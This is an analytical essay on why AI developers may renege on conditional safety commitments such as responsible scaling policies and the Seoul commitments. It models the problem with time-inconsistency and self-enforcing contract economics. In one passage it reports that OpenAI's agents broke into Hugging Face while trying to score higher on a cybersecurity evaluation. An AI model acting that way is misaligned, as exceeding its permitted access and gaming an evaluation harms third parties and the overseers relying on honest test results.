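# Reneging on Conditional AI Safety Obligations When Their Triggers Fire

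## Conditional safety obligations and the ways of not keeping them

A conditional AI safety obligation is a promise or duty to take a stated safety measure if a stated condition is met. The condition is called the trigger, and it fires when it is met. In AI, the trigger is usually a threshold of capability or risk, such as a model being able to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon or do the work of an AI research team. The measure may be tighter security, a restricted release, a delay or a full stop. Since 2023, AI developers have written many such obligations for themselves as voluntary policies. States have had the same kind of duty for much longer, in arms control and elsewhere.

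A developer gives up little by accepting a conditional safety obligation while the trigger looks remote. Keeping the obligation can be very expensive, because the developer may have to hold back a model that it has already paid for and that its rivals are about to match. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it was the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out. A party reneges if, once the trigger has fired or is about to, it does not do what the obligation required as originally accepted, whether or not it has a good reason.

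### The if-then form

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both until they are. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and explained it at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

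Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the footnotes, Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

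Once a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may also store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

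Nobody can observe this trigger directly. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group, but testers obviously can't run it. They use substitutes instead, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism, trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, or sets of questions. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the capability, but one that does well may not have it. Either result can also be misleading, because a model can fail if testers prompt it poorly or pass because it memorised similar questions.

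Developers can leave a margin by acting when tests suggest the triggering capability is near. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, provided for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Even with a margin, there is a lot of room to argue about whether a trigger has fired.

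### Why people who disagree about the risk could sign

Conditional obligations are politically attractive because nobody has to agree that the trigger will ever fire. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect serious safeguards soon, while people who think the worry is overblown can expect to run some tests and carry on. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in a talk that those who think the dangers are far off or simply "BS" have no reason to be upset, because if they are right the policy requires nothing further of them (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*).

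In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon on the existing path. Karnofsky would have preferred a global pause backed by regulation, but thought opinion was too scattered to build a coalition for one and that many more people could agree to a compromise, pausing under stated conditions. Karnofsky also disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

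This is a persuasive account of why people sign, but it is much less reassuring about what they do later. A sceptic who signs because the trigger seems fanciful doesn't expect to have to meet the obligation, but must meet it in full if the trigger fires.

The obligation can still be useful before its trigger fires. Painter reports that company leaders tend to treat security and safety teams as a sideline, but hire more people for them once a written threshold makes clear that those teams could one day delay the next model.

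### METR's proposal and its escape clause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic had published its own policy of this kind, and at a time when METR still had the name ARC Evals. METR asked developers to specify five things:

- the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe (limits);
- the safeguards that they needed to contain the risks (protections);
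- the tests that would give early warning (evaluation);
- their readiness to pause if capabilities outran safeguards (response);
- the means by which others could check all this, including assurance that changes to the policy would not be rushed or opaque (accountability).

METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely for the most extreme capabilities, such as a potential to cause human extinction. It also warned that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks on their own, and presented them as a first step towards regulation.

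A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. A promise to stop or delay when those safeguards are not ready is called a pause commitment.

METR recognized that careful developers might stop scaling while careless ones continued, so it proposed an escape clause, a term written in advance that permits non-performance in stated circumstances. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. To use the clause, the developer had to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It had to make clear that the catastrophic risks were immediate, that its own systems were among the sources, and that it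 was accountable for going ahead. It also had to keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

Those admissions distinguish the clause from a simple exemption. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper also gives a one-sentence version that lets a developer stop adhering to the commitment if an actor not bound by it is close to building a more capable model. This version does not require the developer to admit anything, though Karnofsky refers readers to METR's fuller wording in a note.

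Painter thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else was doing so, and mainly wanted to prevent them from pretending that they still had the risk under control. Painter hoped that if several companies admitted they did not have it under control, the public and governments might impose the red lines on everyone. Painter also conceded that nobody had settled what would count as advocating for state intervention, or how much a company would have to tell the public.

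Karnofsky later lost faith in the mechanism. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet make a convincing case that it is high. Karnofsky expects that a developer invoking the clause in that zone would alarm no one and would teach other developers that they could scrap their commitments once these became inconvenient. Karnofsky also denies that a substantial voluntary pause was ever a core goal. The hope was that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, and that regulators would build on what the companies did. This account fits METR's emphasis on regulation in 2023, but it fits less well with METR's "response" component, which explicitly includes whether the developer is prepared to pause.

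### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had accepted a common set of voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, required each company to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under paragraph IV, companies are to develop and deploy further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the document's strongest sentence, the companies commit, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" when no safeguards can bring its risks under those limits.

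The wording is firm, but each company sets its own thresholds (with input from its home government "as appropriate"), measures its own risk and judges its own mitigations. Under the preamble, companies' "approaches" to meeting the commitments, as detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, may evolve, provided the companies explain the changes publicly, and this includes paragraph IV. This could mean that companies may improve their methods while the promise stands, or that they may revise the promise itself. The text does not settle which.

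By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to an updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve included a provision for updating the policy.

### Four routes of non-performance

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that novices can use to complete at least half of a set of laboratory tasks, and to release it only after outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Novices using its new model complete 60 percent of the tasks, and no outside tester has yet examined the safeguards.

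| Route | What the party does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Keeps the text but reads it, or the measurements, so that the trigger has not fired or demands less | It decides that participants who once took a biology course were not novices, recalculates the score as 45 percent, and releases the model. |
| Goalpost-moving | Changes the trigger or the required action as the trigger comes near or after it fires | It raises the mark from half to three quarters and releases the model. |
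| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement or drops the obligation altogether | It deletes the promise from its policy and releases the model. |
| Open breach | Leaves the obligation standing and does not perform it | It agrees that the trigger has fired and releases the model anyway. |

Reinterpretation will be the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the text stays the same and the decisive choice may be in an unpublished spreadsheet. A reinterpretation may also be correct. For example, someone with two years of university biology is a poor stand-in for a novice. Goalpost-moving leaves a dated edit that outsiders can see if the developer publishes old versions of the text. The edit can change either the trigger or the obligation, so a developer that kept the 50 percent mark but dropped the outside testers would also have moved the goalposts.

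A party that uses an escape clause still keeps its obligation, as long as it meets the clause's terms. A developer that invoked METR's clause, for example, would have to make all the admissions the clause requires. If it relied on the same reasoning without telling anyone, it would break its obligation.

### Judging a breach when the text allows amendment

These distinctions are harder to draw in real frameworks, because the companies that wrote them expected to revise them. In the passages METR collected, Magic, a small AI developer, reserves the right to raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that models beyond it are safe, with approval from its board and input from outside advisers. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, plans to define a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches the current one, which adds a threshold without necessarily removing the old one. If a model appears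 to enable one of Meta's catastrophic threat scenarios, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds some, it updates the framework with new scenarios and assesses the model again. Meta's framework therefore allows its own rules to change after the trigger has fired.

A developer that may amend its policy at any time can argue that no amendment breaks the policy. If that argument always held, every commitment to pause would be only a prediction of what the developer will choose to do. Counting any weakening as a broken promise, however, would mean faulting a developer for correcting a test that turned out to measure nothing.

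The same problem arises in international law when a state makes a declaration without a treaty partner. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded that a state may not arbitrarily revoke such a declaration once it has created legal obligations. The Commission said that deciding whether a revocation is arbitrary should involve considering any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed. The principle covers states, and no court has to apply it to a company's safety policy, but three similar tests work well for AI developers.

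One test is whether the party broke the letter of its promise, which depends on exactly what it promised, who may change the promise, and by what procedure. Some promises are hard to break in this sense. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves final deployment decisions to its chief executive or a delegate, "including accepting any residual risks".

Another test, which a change can fail even if it passes the first, is what the party led others to rely on. Employees, governments and customers mostly hear a summary of the policy and never read the amendment clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. The UK government put the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy in its press release. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision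 in which Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, points out that the company had always kept the power to revise the policy. He also accepts that people easily got the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

The remaining test is whether the change was justified on its merits. This is broader than the Commission's test of changed circumstances, because a rule may have been a mistake from the start. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions only on their merits, with no presumption against change, and warns that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. The warning is reasonable, but dropping the presumption defeats most of the purpose of a promise. After a trigger fires, the party weighing the merits usually stands to gain from a release, and people asked for a commitment in advance because they did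 not want to depend on that party's judgement.

Whether a party reneged depends on both the letter of the obligation and others' reliance on it, because an obligation "as accepted" includes what the party wrote and what it knowingly let others expect. Reneging may still be right on the merits. If the imagined developer's laboratory tasks had turned out to be harmless, raising the threshold would have been sensible, but the developer would still have owed an explanation to everyone who had planned around the old one.

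## Why a promise that was cheap to make becomes costly to keep

A developer that abandons an obligation once the trigger fires may have been sincere when it signed. The standard account of how this happens is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government can get worse results by doing what is best at each moment than by following a rule.

### Time inconsistency

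Suppose society would be best off with no houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it would be best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government announces that it will never build the levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build on the flood plain, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. A promise of protection encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it.

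Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that the government will make its later choices in the same way. Take two periods, with government policies π₁ and π₂, people's decisions x₁ and x₂, and a measure S of how well society does. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy they expect in period 2. When period 2 arrives, x₁ has already happened, and a government that chooses afresh picks the π₂ at which

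∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that chose the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the policy people expect later affects what they do earlier. Unless it is zero, the best plan at the start differs from the best choice later, so the plan is time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is "not due to myopia", since the government weighs the whole future each time it chooses. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem does not require conflicting interests either, since it arises even in a society of identical households.

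A footnote in the 1977 paper extends the argument to plans that depend on observable events, such as conditional safety obligations. Here, x₁ is whatever other people do because of the promise. A government may hold off regulating, or a researcher may take a job at the company. Once the trigger fires, the researcher already works there, so the company no longer needs the promise to recruit them. A company also has a problem that Kydland and Prescott's public-spirited government lacks, because it bears much of the cost of stopping while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

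### When a party signs and when it complies

In a simple model, a party gains b by signing a conditional obligation, perhaps in goodwill, easier recruitment or less pressure for regulation. It thinks the trigger will fire with probability p. If the trigger fires, the party loses C by complying, mostly in revenue and ground to rivals, or R by reneging, through lost trust, departing staff and possible lawsuits.

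A party that looks ahead expects to choose the smaller of C and R, so it signs if b is greater than p × min(C, R). Once the trigger fires, it has already received b and p no longer matters, so it complies only if R is at least C.

Let b = 1, C = 40 and R = 10, in arbitrary units.

| Party's estimate of p | Expected cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of reneging at R = 10 | Signs at R = 10? | Signs at R = 40? |
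|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3 | No | No |

The party that puts p at 0.02 can sign in good faith, because its expected loss from keeping the promise is 0.8, less than the 1 it gains by signing. The party at 0.3 declines, because its expected loss would be 3 even if it planned to renege. The party at 0.05 would lose by signing if it meant to keep the promise, so it signs only because it can lose less by reneging, as does any party that puts p between 0.025 and 0.1. If the trigger fires, each signatory would lose 40 by complying but only 10 by reneging, so they all renege, including the one that signed in good faith.

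A conditional promise can cost far more when it comes due than when it is made. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) estimates the cost of a different conditional promise, in which AI firms would pledge in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. Its example is a firm that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060 and therefore owes about $488 billion a year from then on. If those profits were certain, the pledge would cost the firm $64.9 billion in present value, discounted at 10 percent a year. With a 1 percent chance of such profits, the expected cost would be $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

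O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law should permit the pledge because courts judge a company's decision by its prospects at the time. They compared the pledge to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. This is a good argument for letting the firm sign, but the directors of 2060 would face a bill of $488 billion a year.

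### The sceptics who sign

At R = 10, only parties that put p below 0.1 sign, so the signatories are those that least expect to have to keep the promise. If they are right, the trigger rarely fires and nobody finds out whether they would have complied, so the promise is tested mostly when they were wrong.

This selection is only a tendency, and it depends on every party gaining the same b. A company that recruits people who worry about AI risk may gain much more from signing than its competitors do. With b = 5, even the party at 0.3 signs. Some real signatories did take the danger seriously, and such a company may also see a benefit in complying that the model has so far left out. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what a party will do later. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), a theoretical paper on contracts, treats this as a problem of hidden types. A contract is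 only partly credible when the other side thinks it may be dealing with either someone who will honour it or someone who will renege.

The obvious remedy is to raise R, which adds little to a sincere sceptic's expected cost. At R = 40, complying is as good as reneging, and the party at 0.02 still signs, with an expected cost of 0.8 instead of 0.2. At R = 45, it strictly prefers to comply, and its expected cost stays at 0.8 because it no longer plans to incur R. The party at 0.05 drops out. A developer that calls the trigger wildly improbable but refuses a serious penalty for reneging therefore gives others some reason to doubt its stated estimate, though it may be refusing partly because it distrusts whoever would impose the penalty.

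A stronger promise does not necessarily increase R, what a developer loses by reneging. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless*, reneging voids the contract, and the law then determines what each side gets. A borrower who defaults loses the same assets whatever interest rate the contract promised. If an AI developer's R works the same way, promising a full stop instead of a short delay raises C, what it loses by complying, without raising R, so the developer is more likely to break the stronger promise. Reputation may work differently, since the public probably minds a large breach more than a small one. In that case, the developer may lose least by falling slightly short of its promise.

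C can also grow after signing. If competition is fiercer than expected and C reaches 60, an R of 40 is no longer enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to overpower them. It distinguishes measures that work through costs from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. A developer that has made itself unable to release doesn't need to compare R with C, however high C rises.

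### When a fired trigger changes a sceptic's mind

So far, the party's only reason to comply has been to avoid R. But it may also want the protection it promised. Let V be the value the party places on that protection after the trigger has fired. The party now complies if R + V is at least C. If R = 10 and C = 40, it complies when V is 35, because the total is 45, but not when V is 5, because the total is only 15.

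One simple way to model V is to multiply how much complying reduces the risk of disaster by how much the party would lose in a disaster. If the party would lose 500, a reduction of one percentage point gives V = 5 and a reduction of seven points gives V = 35.

Whether a fired trigger raises V depends on what the sceptic doubted. If they thought models were at least thirty years from being able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, they learn something important when a model does it. A sceptic who thought such coaching would never lead to a real weapon learns very little, and will probably say the threshold was in the wrong place.

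An actual failure may be harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of fast AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it forced the company to pause its own training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

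Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also changed position in 2026. He had long taken the risks seriously but doubted that a pause would achieve much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He attributes the change to the Hugging Face attack and the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. In terms of the model, V had risen partly because the danger was closer and partly because researchers could make better use of the time.

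### Why V stays small if rivals carry on

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only the first of his three steps unilaterally, by giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The other two, which include limits on the pace of progress, depend on coordination among companies and then among governments, so a party can believe the danger is grave and still expect its own pause to achieve very little.

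For the party that would lose 500 in a disaster, V depends on whether other developers also stop. If every leading developer stops, the risk might fall by seven percentage points, so V is 35. If this party stops alone and the others build the same model a few months later, the risk might fall by one percentage point, so V is 5. The party complies in the first case and reneges in the second, even though its beliefs about the danger are the same in both.

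Anthropic has argued that it would achieve little by pausing alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner is but "accomplishes much less" than an agreed one, according to the newspaper Dawn. Kaplan was defending a policy change that left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules, so he had an interest in the conclusion. However, a Lawfare article that suggested stopping might be the responsible course for developers also concluded that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the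 US government to support work on tools for slowing everyone.

Anthropic's delay of its next model in late 2026 gives a rough idea of how much ground a company gives up by pausing and how much time the pause gains. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, while other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland's (2026) median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low.

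Lifland expected more from another measure that Anthropic was trying, a 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research. Based on modelling, Lifland estimated that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. An obligation can evidently be burdensome and still achieve little, so a drafter who wants the signatory to comply should look for measures that achieve a lot with little burden.

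A developer or country with a clear lead is an important exception. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader pauses, those ideas stop spreading as the gap closes, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up. In Gan's illustrative scenario, unpaced development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best pause by one side alone lowers that to 29 percent, and a 24-month pause by both lowers it to 6.7 percent. Gan says these figures are not estimates, but they show that V need not be negligible for a leader.

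V can also be negative. In the same scenario, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A developer that expects its obligation to have this effect has a serious reason to reconsider it, though this conclusion depends on the assumed scenario.

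If the danger is great enough, parties may stop without any promise. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leading state and the lagging state each have a level of catastrophic risk above which they would pause even if the other raced on. When both think the risk is lower than that, fear of being overtaken drives them to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a related result for two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither firm would gain by leaving on its own. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a firm's best choice depends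 on what it expects the other to do. A sceptic's V may therefore rise because of what its rivals do, without new evidence about the danger.

### A model in which firms want to stay

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) offers a more hopeful model. It starts from an existing model of an AI race, in which a firm can go faster by spending less on safety, and adds a pledge to donate a share of the winner's profits. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs.

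Sharing the prize makes losing less bad, so the leading firm has less reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, the winner's safety level is the leader's capability advantage divided by "enmity", a measure of how bad each firm finds losing to another. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value 80 percent as much as having the money themselves, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72.

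Bova and colleagues then find that firms that signed before they knew who was ahead would rarely want to leave once they found out, and often have more reason to sign at that later stage. Signatories in this model get more careful rivals in return for their pledge, so their equivalent of V is high.

However, this result concerns firms that are still racing. With the numbers above, a firm that has already won safely would value the prize at 0.9 if it donated half and at 1 if it kept everything. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might renege, and might even be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but their test of whether firms want to leave does not cover the moment after a firm wins. That moment most resembles a fired trigger, because the winner has already benefited from the other firms' restraint.

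### Measuring in one's own favour

A developer that judges for itself whether the trigger has fired can also renege by reading its tests too generously and declaring that it has not. If outsiders discover this with probability d, the expected penalty is d × R. With R at 40 and d at 0.1, that is 4, so a developer that would gain nothing from an open breach still has a strong incentive to misread its own results. Leaving V aside, it will measure honestly only if d × R is at least C. With C at 40, even an R of 100 would require a 40 percent chance of detection. Raising the penalty for an open breach without improving detection therefore mostly encourages developers to reinterpret their results.

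None of this requires anyone to falsify a result. Suppose that a test flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. The developer repeats the test only when it comes out positive, and accepts that the trigger has fired only if both results are positive. If the two runs are independent, the developer now catches 64 percent of dangerous models, or 51 percent if it also requires a third positive result. Repeating positive results also removes false alarms, so there is a good reason for each retest, but the process is biased because the developer never rechecks negative results.

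*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a wider conflict of interest in which developers decide when their own systems are too risky to release while also trying to improve capabilities, move quickly and win customers. This can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Karnofsky has also described pressure on risk assessment at Anthropic. A policy's wording can make it easier to give in to this pressure. According to Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's framework at the time let the company deploy only models whose "post-mitigation" risk score was "medium" or lower. A generous assessment of the company's own safeguards would therefore have been enough to keep a model's score within that limit.

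The usual advice is to define the trigger early and have someone outside the company judge whether it has been met. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that nobody debates them once results come in. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that when thresholds change through an unspecified process, even an outside reviewer may be unable to tell whether a model met one. Reviewers may also have reason to be lenient if they sell the company other services, and employees may not tell them everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore recommends that outside evaluators keep full editorial control and receive no payments that depend on their conclusions.

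Outsiders also can't measure a model they don't know exists, and a developer's strongest model may be one that only its own staff have seen. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less able to sustain a slower pace when each can hide its internal capabilities until deployment, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Telling a sound revision from reneging

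Kydland and Prescott's government learns nothing between announcing its policy and abandoning it, and could have foreseen that it would want to build the levees. This suggests asking what a party that revises its obligation has learned that it didn't expect when it signed. That complying is expensive is a poor answer, because the obligation was meant for when complying would be expensive. That rivals are carrying on is not much better, since METR foresaw this in 2023 and proposed an escape clause for it. Evidence that a test measures the wrong thing or that a safeguard doesn't reduce the risk is a good answer.

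Every levee would pass Karnofsky's proposed test of judging revisions only on their merits, because building one is the best choice once the houses are there. The test misses the harm that comes from people knowing in advance that the government will reason this way.

A sound revision can look the same as a self-serving one. Suppose one developer signs with V at 35, then learns that the required safeguard barely works and lowers V to 5, while another has put V at 5 all along. With R = 10 and C = 40, both stop complying, and both will probably say that the safeguard was ineffective. Their other choices may show which one learned something. That developer should want to change the rule even for a model nowhere near the trigger, and should be willing to accept a better safeguard that is about as burdensome. Openness about a change is also some evidence of good faith, though an announced change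 can still be a bad one. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares versions of developers' safety frameworks and separates announced changes from unannounced ones.

The model cannot show why a particular developer acted as it did, because its units are invented and outsiders can't observe V. A developer may keep its promise because it fears the consequences of breaking it, because it believes in the safeguard, or because the safeguard was ready in time and C was therefore small. The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker, although its safety staff and its sales staff may put very different values on V, and it leaves out the possibility that people keep a promise simply because they made it. Finally, the party in the model faces the choice only once. Real developers release several models a year and deal with the same regulators, employees and rivals each time, so reneging once may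 harm them more than the model allows for.

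## Formal models of what could make the promise hold

Economists have long studied agreements that no court will enforce, where each party's only reason to comply is what it expects to gain from the others later. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers keeping it to breaking it at every point.

### The party that has to pay is the one tempted to leave

In Thomas and Worrall's *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), a firm offers a worker a wage that is steadier than the market wage. The worker could earn more elsewhere when the market wage is high, and the firm could hire someone else for less when it is low. Either can leave without penalty, so the side tempted to leave is always the one the agreement is currently hurting, and it stays only because it expects to benefit later.

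In the best contract the worker and firm can sustain, there is a range of contract wages for each market wage, and the contract wage changes only as far as it must to get back into that range. If the old wage is 20 and the range is now 24 to 33, the new wage is 24, even if the market wage is 30. Thomas and Worrall (2007) explain in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* that the wage rises only when the worker would otherwise be about to leave, and falls only when the firm would.

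*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives the general condition for two people with fluctuating incomes to keep helping each other. Their arrangement survives if and only if, at every date and in every circumstance, each person does at least as well by paying and staying as by keeping the money and never getting help again. A single circumstance in which one of them would rather leave breaks the arrangement, even if it is worthwhile on average.

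In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each person has an even chance of receiving everything or nothing in each period and values an amount at its square root. If next period counts half as much as this one, equal sharing fails because the lucky person gets 1.5 by leaving and 1.41 by staying. Equal sharing succeeds once next period counts about 0.59 times as much as this one. Kocherlakota's later article, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), finds that sufficiently patient people should share risk fully in the long run, while the best arrangement for less patient people always leaves some risk unshared.

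### How large a cost the future can support

The same reasoning gives a simple limit on C, the cost of complying once the trigger fires. Let g be what a party gains in each period from others' continued cooperation, such as a rival's restraint or a regulator's trust. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. If it complies, it loses C now and receives g in every later period. If it reneges, it saves C, and the others stop cooperating for good. What it would lose is

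g(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = gδ/(1−δ),

so it complies only if C is no greater than gδ/(1−δ). This puts a figure on R, the loss from reneging, which the one-shot model simply assumed.

With g = 2, the limit is 18 when δ is 0.9 but only 2 when δ is 0.5. Even a patient developer can have a low δ. If it cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a 50 percent chance that the race will be over by then and that it will no longer need anyone's cooperation, its δ is 0.5. This is a particular problem for conditional safety obligations, because the most dangerous capabilities are also the ones most likely to decide a race.

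The limit of 18 also assumes that the others never resume cooperation. If they resume it after three periods, the party loses only 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 4.9. Customers who like the new model and regulators who need the developer's help may well cooperate again that soon.

If the trigger can fire again, g has to be net of expected future payments. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 a period and the party has a one in ten chance each period of having to pay 10. Then g is 2 and the limit is 18, so the party pays. If the payment is 20 instead, g falls to 1 and the limit to 9, so the party reneges.

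Kocherlakota shows that people can sustain full risk sharing more easily when life without the arrangement is riskier. By the same logic, a developer has more to lose by causing a breakdown in cooperation if it expects an all-out race to follow and wants to avoid one.

### Splitting the obligation into steps

An obligation that costs 30 is over the limit of 18. Splitting it into three steps of 10, one per period, doesn't solve this if only one party has steps to take. Each step is well under the limit, but at the first step the party can see that leaving would save it the cost of all three, which is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1 today. This is still over the limit, and it is less than 30 only because part of the cost is postponed.

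Splitting a concession into steps does help if the other side also concedes in steps. Suppose two rivals must each make a concession that lowers its own payoff by 30 and raises the other's by 36. If they concede all at once, each can hold back, keep the 30 and lose only future cooperation worth 18, since the other's concession has already arrived. If they concede in thirds, a party that holds back at the first step also forfeits the rival's second and third steps, each worth 12 when it comes.

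| Step | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving if only this party pays | Lost by leaving if the rival pays in steps too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.1 | 18 | 38.5 |
| Second | 19 | 18 | 28.8 |
| Third | 10 | 18 | 18 |

A party acting alone would leave at the first step, even though it would have been willing to take the third. If a rival takes matching steps, it stays throughout. A lone developer can do something similar by making each later step depend on a new test. If it thinks each further step has only an even chance of coming due, its expected loss from the whole series is 10 + 4.5 + 2.0, or about 16.5, and it will take the first step. This is an improvement partly because the developer has promised less.

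Spreading the payments over enough periods also works. Twelve payments of 2.5 cost just under 18 in today's terms. But a safeguard phased in over twelve periods may come too late to help.

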